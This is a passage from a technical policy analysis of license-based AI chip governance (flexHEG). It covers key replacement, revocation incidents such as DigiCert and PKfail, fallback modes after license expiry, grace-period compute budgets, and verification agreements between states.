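Aarne and Petrie propose expiring firmware for flexHEG, which can work even on hidden chips because an onboard clock enforces the expiry. If each new version also carried a new license public key, a thief's forged licenses would stop working once the old version expired. With three-month firmware lifetimes, that would happen an average of 45 days after a theft at a random time. Routine replacement would limit the damage even from an unnoticed theft, provided the thief couldn't steal the next key in the same way.

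This protection depends on keeping the firmware-signing keys safe, because a thief who could sign firmware could extend the life of the old version. Deadlock among the signers is one risk. Another is that a spare chip stored in a warehouse for six months would be locked when its owner installed it, so chips would have to accept new firmware while locked.

Using several signature schemes on one chip requires neither a message nor a clock. Petrie proposed the mix of block types mainly in case someone broke one algorithm, but it also helps against theft if the issuer keeps each scheme's key in a different place. Suppose a chip needs three keys, and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of theft and a 1 percent chance of loss in a year. The chance that a thief gets all three is one in a billion, while the chance that the issuer loses at least one, which permanently disables the chip, is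 about 3 percent. Because the issuer cannot replace a key in the circuit, a stolen key keeps working, and the protection can only weaken as the chip ages.

### A safe order for replacing a key

In Petrie's firmware design, the manufacturer can replace the license public key with a firmware update. Suppose chips run version 7, which trusts only key A, and someone has stolen A. The issuer creates key B, and the change then takes four steps:

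1. **Distribute the new key.** The manufacturer releases version 8, which trusts both A and B. Owners install it and restart their chips, which can still use stored licenses signed with A.
2. **Confirm receipt.** Each chip sends an attestation that it is running version 8, and the issuer contacts the owners of any that haven't.
3. **Issue new licenses.** The issuer signs licenses with B, including enough spares to replace those that owners have stored.
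4. **Withdraw trust from the old key.** The manufacturer releases version 9, which trusts only B. Owners install it and raise the chip's minimum version to 9, so that older versions can never run again.

If an owner went straight from version 7 to version 9, the restart would erase the license in use, and the chip would reject all its stored licenses because they were signed with A. It would halt until a license signed with B arrived. If the issuer skipped the second step and 1 percent of a million chips had missed version 8, those 10,000 chips would halt soon after the issuer stopped signing with A. They would recover once their owners loaded the new firmware, so they would be locked out but not bricked.

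The issuer gains little by risking a lockout to replace a stolen license-signing key quickly. Forged licenses work on every chip until the last step, but a smuggler would not install version 9 anyway, and if version 7 has an expiry date, rushing honest owners won't make it expire sooner. Speed matters more if the thief is sending out malicious licenses.

Replacing a stolen firmware-signing key is more urgent and more difficult. The manufacturer can't safely use the stolen key to distribute a new one, because the thief could also use it to sign a newer firmware version that accepts only the thief's key. Chips would need, from the start, to support a second firmware key that is kept offline and can override the first.

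The chips need not all take the last step at once. Each chip could drop key A automatically after accepting its first few licenses signed with B. A chip that had missed the change would keep accepting A, and someone with only the stolen key could not trigger the switch.

### DigiCert's mass revocation

In July 2024, DigiCert, a large American certificate issuer, had to revoke 83,267 website certificates because its system had sometimes left an underscore out of the random code that customers used to prove they controlled a web address. Customers added the code to the address's DNS records, and in one format it had to begin with an underscore (DigiCert, 2024). There was a negligible chance that the omission had let anyone obtain a false certificate, but industry rules required DigiCert to revoke the certificates within 24 hours of discovering the problem.

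Mozilla's public incident tracker shows that DigiCert at first expected no delay. It then had to reach 6,807 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*. DigiCert's own account, Rowley's *DigiCert* (2024), reports that many customers didn't see the notice in time and some mistook the email for phishing. Most, including some who had automated the process, couldn't replace their certificates within a day.

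One customer, Alegeus Technologies, won a temporary restraining order that barred DigiCert from revoking its certificates. The court granted the order about 20 hours after the revocation notice, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs* (2025). DigiCert then gave everyone up to five days. It tried to work out which customers had exceptional reasons for delay, but the requests overwhelmed its staff. It finished revoking the website certificates on 3 August.

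DigiCert set a date for withdrawing the old certificates before it knew whether customers had installed new ones. An AI chip issuer could check installation more easily, because it would have fewer customers and chips could report their firmware version automatically. But each dispute would involve far more money, so chip owners would have at least as much reason to sue. A court could order the issuer to keep honoring a stolen key for one customer's chips.

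During the public discussion afterward, one participant argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers later. That would have left no time for a court order. With AI chips, revoking first would lock customers out without warning because of a problem at the issuer.

### PKfail and the keys marked "do not trust"

PKfail is a flaw in how manufacturers handled keys for Secure Boot, the system that checks a PC's startup software. Microsoft (2025) describes a hierarchy of keys with the platform key, which usually belongs to the PC's manufacturer, at the top. The platform key controls the enrollment keys, whose holders can change the PC's lists of trusted signers and blocked software. Someone with the platform key's private half could therefore approve malicious startup software or block Windows from starting.

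Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) found that hundreds of device models had shipped with example platform keys that firmware suppliers had created and shared among several manufacturers. Many of the keys' certificates had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. One private key had been public on GitHub for about six months in 2023. Binarly later found that key's certificate in 364 products from companies including Acer, Dell, Intel and Lenovo.

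Expiry dates did not stop this. The leaked key's certificate expired in November 2021, but Binarly found it in firmware from as late as June 2024. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports that 791 of the 10,095 firmware images uploaded to Binarly's checking service, or 7.8 percent, contained an untrusted platform key. (Pagani gives 8.5 percent, apparently because he divided by the number of safe images.) The affected devices included medical equipment, cash machines and voting machines. People may have been more likely to upload firmware they already suspected, but the rate was similar, at 10 percent, in Binarly's own collection of 80,000 images.

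Unlike a Boot Guard key, a platform key sits in rewritable memory, so this mistake could be fixed. CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates responses to security flaws, advised owners to install new firmware and pointed to a tool that replaces the test key. By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had seen almost no vulnerable firmware that year. That is good evidence that manufacturers stopped making the mistake, but it doesn't show how many owners fixed older machines, and nobody had built in a way to confirm that a machine had received the fix.

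In July 2024 Microsoft added some startup software with a known flaw to its revocation list, but the UEFI Forum, which then kept the list that other suppliers relied on, didn't add the same entries. For about six months, devices that took their updates from the Forum's list still accepted software that attackers knew how to exploit. If several states each kept a revocation list for chips, they would need to prevent similar mismatches between their lists.

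### Microsoft's 2011 certificates

Microsoft has been carrying out a planned replacement on a much larger scale. Windows PCs had relied on the same Secure Boot certificates since 2011, and these expired on 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026. Microsoft created their successors in 2023 and could take its time over the replacement because no key had been stolen.

The rollout roughly followed the safe order. Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026) describes about two years of cautious, phased distribution, with checks for firmware that might not handle the update. According to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 and 10 June updates push Secure Boot certificates*, a PC got the new certificates automatically only after sending enough signs of successful updates. In June 2026 Microsoft extended automatic delivery to most supported consumer PCs. According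 to Windows Report's *Microsoft Explains What Happens if PCs Miss June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline*, server administrators had to apply the certificates manually, and some PCs also needed new firmware from a manufacturer that might no longer support them.

The deadline passed without a mass lockout because Secure Boot doesn't stop a PC from starting when a certificate expires. Five days after the last expiry, Maldonado (2026) reported in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that PCs without the new certificates were still starting. However, Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that PCs that miss the key replacement can no longer receive fixes for their startup software or new entries for the revocation list.

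Microsoft avoided a lockout partly by delaying revocation of the 2011 certificates. A PC can keep trusting them after they expire, until someone revokes them. Tittel (2026), in *Revoking P16 CA-2011 Breaks Secure Boot Stalemate*, describes doing the revocation himself on a laptop about two weeks after the October expiry. An issuer of chip licenses could also delay revocation to avoid locking out honest owners, but stolen keys would then keep working on chips that never updated.

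PCs that miss another Microsoft certificate replacement, due in 2027, will face more serious consequences. PCs use a separate set of certificates to recognize the Windows Update servers, and these expire on 17 May and 19 June that year. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* warns that PCs without the new certificates will lose access to Windows Update, which would normally deliver them. Owners of supported PCs will then have to download the update separately and install it by hand. Licensed chips would need a similar manual route, because a chip in storage during a key replacement might no longer trust the server that held its new firmware.

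## What a chip should do when its license runs out

A chip fails closed if it stops when permission is missing, and fails open if it carries on. In a fallback mode, it keeps working, but only slowly or only on certain tasks.

Failing closed protects whoever relies on the limits, such as a regulator trying to disable smuggled chips or a state that fears a rival's AI program, but any long outage at the issuer also stops honest owners' chips. Failing open protects owners from such outages, but a smuggler could keep a chip running indefinitely by unplugging its network cable. A fallback mode should give honest owners enough computing for urgent work and leave violators too little to be useful. Whether any one setting can do both depends on what honest owners and violators want to compute.

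Most published designs, including both of Petrie's, fail closed, meaning that the chip stops working without a valid license. The security module that CNAS proposed in 2024 would also block a chip with out-of-date firmware, so a missed update could stop a chip whose license was still valid. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether an unlicensed chip would shut down or run at reduced capacity, and whether designers would restrict one function, such as memory transfers, or all of them.

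### Slowing to 1 percent

RAND's 2024 proposal, as Ansari describes it, would cut a GPU to 1 percent of its computational performance when its license expires, so a fleet of 100,000 chips would have the computing power of 1,000.

Limiting chips to 1 percent of full speed leaves a violator with very little computing power. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and a training run uses 40 percent of that. At full speed, 100,000 chips would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, but at 1 percent they would need nearly eight years. A smuggler who bought 1,000 chips and ran them at 1 percent would have the computing power of ten chips at full speed.

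One percent of normal speed may also be too little for a hospital. A program that normally analyzes a scan in 10 seconds would take almost 17 minutes, which might be acceptable for a routine check but not for a stroke patient. A large cloud company could spread urgent work across many slow chips, if the work divides easily and normally needs less than 1 percent of the company's capacity. A hospital with eight busy chips of its own would have no such reserve.

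The effect also depends on which part of the chip slows down. When a language model writes for one user at a time, the chip spends most of its time fetching the model from memory, not doing arithmetic. Cutting only arithmetic to 1 percent of its normal speed might hardly slow this work, but it would slow training almost a hundredfold because training keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. This would help hospitals, but also anyone running a stolen model. Restricting memory, as Ma and Forzani's circuits do, would slow text generation much more.

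Petrie's embedded off-switch would need changes to support a 1 percent mode, because its security blocks either permit an operation or don't. After its allowance ran out, a block could permit one operation every hundred clock cycles, but thousands of blocks would have to do this in sync or the chip's results would still be wrong. With this mode, a chip that restarted during an issuer outage would run slowly instead of not at all.

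According to Ansari, RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel is now discontinuing the program. Intel On Demand was never a close precedent for lockout, because a customer without a license still had a working processor.

### What a grace period costs

Chips could instead run at full speed for a set time after their licenses expire, which would give engineers time to repair the issuer's systems. But a chip would get the same grace period if the issuer had refused its license on purpose. There are 2,592,000 seconds in 30 days, so in that time 100,000 of the chips described above could perform

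10^15 × 0.4 × 100,000 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

A 30-day grace period would keep a hospital running through almost any outage, but it would also leave time for a very large forbidden training run. O'Gara and colleagues note that a US executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That order has since been revoked. Ansari explains that the European Union's AI Act, which is in force, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

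| Grace period | Operations by 1,000 chips | By 10,000 chips | By 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^22 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 3 days | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

With 100,000 chips, a violator would reach the European threshold in about three days. A two-day grace period would be too short for that and would still cover an outage as long as O2's. But the grace period adds to whatever time remains on the license. If owners renew 30-day licenses halfway through, a chip runs for another 22.5 days on average after a refusal. A 30-day grace period would extend that to 52.5 days, enough for the 100,000 chips to perform 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

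Anyone who uses the grace period this way loses the use of the chips when it ends. A company would be unlikely to give up 100,000 chips for one training run, but a state might if it believed the run would put it decisively ahead, especially if it also had older chips that need no license.

Slowing the chips in stages would reduce how much computing they could do after their licenses ran out. If they ran at full speed for two days and at a tenth of full speed for the next 28, a fleet of 100,000 chips could perform 1.7 × 10^25 operations, about a sixth as many as in a full-speed month. Owners would have two days to move urgent work to the front of the queue.

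The chip also has to keep a record of having used its grace period. Petrie's main security block loses all its stored data when the power goes off. If each block started up with an allowance, an owner could restart the chip whenever the allowance ran low and never need a license. Petrie's alternative block, which permanently sets a fuse-like bit for each license, could record each grace period in the same way. The chip would then have a fixed number of grace periods over its life.

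### Small clusters and approved workloads

FlexHEG's designers propose that a chip could revert to a baseline ruleset when its license or rules expire. This is a simple set of rules that always allows some kinds of computing. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because no later rule could take the permitted computing away. The baseline ruleset could allow any work on a small enough cluster, and could let clusters of any size run particular workloads that named authorities had approved.

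Under the small-cluster rule, each guarantee processor would have to confirm how many chips are connected to it and how much data can leave the group. Aarne and Petrie suggest setting the maximum cluster size to match what criminals could build from consumer chips anyway. If the maximum were 16 chips, a cluster running at the speed used above would need about 50 years to perform 10^25 operations. Sixteen H100s also have enough memory to run a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at one byte per parameter, so a hospital could keep using even a large model.

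A violator would try to make many small clusters work together. An owner of 100,000 chips could split them into 6,250 clusters of 16 that exchange updates during training. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full update is 20 gigabytes. If each cluster could send only a million bits a second, sending that update would take 44 hours. But compressing it a hundredfold would cut this to 27 minutes, and training methods that need little communication are improving quickly. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. He found no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate large-scale computing.

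Tight limits on outgoing data wouldn't affect a hospital much, because large scans go in and only short reports come out. They also wouldn't stop someone from running thousands of copies of an existing model to write malicious software, since that output is also small. The comparison with consumer chips is weak here because a criminal might manage to build one small cluster from gaming hardware, but not 6,250 of them. A rule that each chip checks for itself can't limit how many clusters one person owns.

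Approved workloads would be exempt from the size limit. An authority could sign a particular model with particular safeguards, or a common scientific simulation, and chips would run it with or without a license. Petrie and colleagues point out that if authorities approved most popular models, most chips that run finished models might never need a license, and owners would apply for one mainly to do development work. A lockout would then interrupt research but leave most everyday services running.

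The approvals would have to be irrevocable, or an authority could cause a lockout by withdrawing them. Petrie and colleagues warn that people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release. Chips could still run an approved model after such a discovery, because nobody could withdraw the approval. Honest users would also have trouble running new versions of their models. If a hospital retrained its scanning model during a lockout, its chips would reject the new version until somebody approved it.

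Aarne and Petrie divide chips into research chips and deployment chips, which run finished models. Under this division, a baseline would keep deployment chips from doing research. But some work that makes models more capable happens during use. Ansari lists giving a finished model more computing time for each answer as one way around training thresholds. A developer could also use deployment chips to generate practice answers, then train a new model on the best of them elsewhere. The more strictly the baseline limited such work, the more ordinary services it would interrupt.

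A baseline would also make disagreements between states less dangerous. If they couldn't agree on new rules before the old ones expired, chips would fall back to the baseline instead of locking down, so no state could threaten to stop hospitals' chips by withholding its signature. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

But they admit that a baseline would be "technically very challenging" to build into early versions of flexHEG, and suggest that designers could perhaps add it later. One reason, according to Petrie and colleagues, is that a chip falls back to its baseline when its owner hasn't installed an update, so nobody can reliably force owners to update the baseline itself. If a flaw let a cluster of 10,000 chips pass for a cluster of 16, an owner could exploit it for as long as the chips lasted. The first flexHEG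 chips with expiring rules might therefore have to fail closed, while the issuer's systems were also new and more likely to break down.

### Licenses held in reserve

Owners could also keep spare licenses for use in an outage. A 30-day supply gives a violator as much time as a 30-day grace period, because the issuer can't recall licenses an owner has already stored. Attestations could stop an owner from storing more than the permitted number, but not from using those licenses after the issuer stops granting new ones. Petrie recommends choosing the number of licenses per chip so that the regulator can still stop chips in an emergency.

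An advantage of reserves over a grace period built into every chip is that the issuer can give different owners different amounts. Suppose that 1,000 of a cloud company's 100,000 chips serve hospitals and get 30 days of spare licenses, while the rest get two days. If the company used every chip for a forbidden run, the reserves would allow 7.9 × 10^24 operations, about 10^24 of them on the hospital chips. If all the chips had 30 days, the reserves would allow 1.04 × 10^26. Deciding which chips qualify is difficult because the issuer doesn't know who the company's customers are, and the company has an incentive to overstate how many chips serve hospitals.

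The issuer could seal the emergency licenses so that an inspector could see whether anyone had opened them early. A hospital might keep them in a tamper-evident bag, or a third party might hold them and release them only after a confirmed outage. The licenses would work even if the issuer lost its key. A government that controlled the issuer couldn't stop the chips until the sealed licenses ran out, though it could refuse to issue new ones.

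Sealed emergency licenses are hard to number because Petrie's firmware accepts a license only if its ID is higher than the last one it accepted. A sealed license numbered 51 becomes useless once the chip accepts ordinary license 51. If the sealed license is instead numbered 1,000, using it makes the chip reject every ordinary license below that, and a limit on how far the counter can jump would block the sealed license. The issuer could replace the sealed licenses at every renewal, or designers could give them a separate counter.

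Petrie's main embedded off-switch needs fresh nonces, so nobody can seal licenses for it in advance. A hospital network could instead keep a sealed hardware security module that signs a limited number of licenses and then stops. Running 1,000 chips for 30 days would require 60 million signatures if each chip had a thousand blocks and each block needed two licenses per day. Someone who stole the module could use those signatures to run 60,000 chips for half a day. A thief might also extract the key, which would be more dangerous because the key would work on every other chip that trusted it.

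Licenses could also be delivered by satellite link, courier or the physical media that Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow. This would deal with a cut cable or a failed internet provider and, unlike a reserve, would give a violator no extra time. It helps only if the issuer can still sign licenses, so it would not solve the problem of a lost key or a government that refused to sign. A slow satellite link would be enough. At a million bits a second, the 100 megabytes of requests from 10,000 chips with embedded off-switches would take 13 minutes to send, and the replies, about 640 megabytes if each signature takes up 64 bytes, would take 85 minutes.

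### Chips that report but never stop

If a missing message could never stop a chip, this kind of lockout would be impossible. Aarne and Petrie describe an agreement in which chips would verify compliance with agreed limits but not enforce them. The participating states would put flexHEG in at least a large share of their data-center AI chips and use it to prove that they were following the limits. If a state broke the limits or stopped providing proof, the others would retaliate, probably in part by abandoning the limits too.

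Aarne and Petrie think that a verification agreement may be more stable than one whose rules the chips enforce. Suppose a state secretly learns to bypass the rules on its own chips. If its rivals' chips still enforce them, the rivals can't respond until they find a way to unlock their chips too, and the cheating state builds a lead in the meantime. Under a verification agreement, the rivals can start racing as soon as they detect the cheating, which makes cheating less tempting.

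A simple version of their argument shows how much this might matter. Let the current balance of power be worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe 0. If a state that cheats first has a 75 percent chance of winning, and racing carries a probability *p* of catastrophe, cheating is worth

(1 − *p*) × 0.75 × 1.5

The value of cheating falls below 1 once *p* exceeds 11 percent, close to the 10 percent that Aarne and Petrie give for similar assumptions. If a smaller head start gave the cheater a 60 percent chance of winning, cheating would be worth less than 1 even with no risk of catastrophe. If the chance were 90 percent, *p* would have to exceed 26 percent to deter cheating. The size of the head start therefore matters at least as much as fear of a disaster, although this result depends on states valuing a win only moderately more than the current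 balance.

The argument also requires that states detect cheating soon enough to respond. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that enforced rules would be more stable if a state could gain a decisive advantage, or cause a catastrophe, by breaking the limits very briefly. With nearly continuous verification, a state would have perhaps only hours to do this, and in April 2025 they did not think it plausible that one could.

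Verification would also avoid what Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement, which is political. Aarne and Petrie add that chip owners would always know what they were being asked to prove and could refuse an unlawful request.

The states give up automatic enforcement. A smuggled chip would keep running at full speed, and Petrie and colleagues note that terrorist groups may not care about punishment while powerful states may be able to resist it. Verification also can't resolve what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem", in which a state hides chips and says it has lost them. Licensing would let the other states refuse permission for those chips and be fairly confident that they had stopped, but without it they would have to take the state's word or search for the chips.

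If a verification system stopped delivering reports, the chips would keep working, but the other states might wonder whether a server had failed or a forbidden run had begun. An attacker could try to provoke a crisis by blocking the reports, though the chips' owners could prove later what the chips had been doing. Petrie and colleagues propose that guarantee processors issue verifiable receipts for each piece of work, including idle time, which owners could add up and compare with a data center's total capacity. If receipts covered 95 percent of what 100,000 chips could have done in 30 days, the missing 5 percent would be at most about 5 × 10^24 operations at the training speed used above, half the European threshold.

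Petrie and colleagues also describe a compromise called a binding commitment. An owner voluntarily places a chip under a rule for a fixed time and can't cancel the rule early, and other states can check that it is in place. The rule ends when the time runs out, so a failed server or a missing signature can't lock the chip. States could promise to renew each commitment well before it expired, for example 30 days early, so that a state planning to leave would have to give its rivals a month's warning. Binding commitments wouldn't stop smugglers, because smugglers would never agree to them.

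Neither flexHEG's verifiable claims nor off-switches are available yet, and Ansari rates both as "requires R&D". Inspectors could start visiting data centers now, but inspections take a lot of labor, and inspectors can't watch chips continuously.
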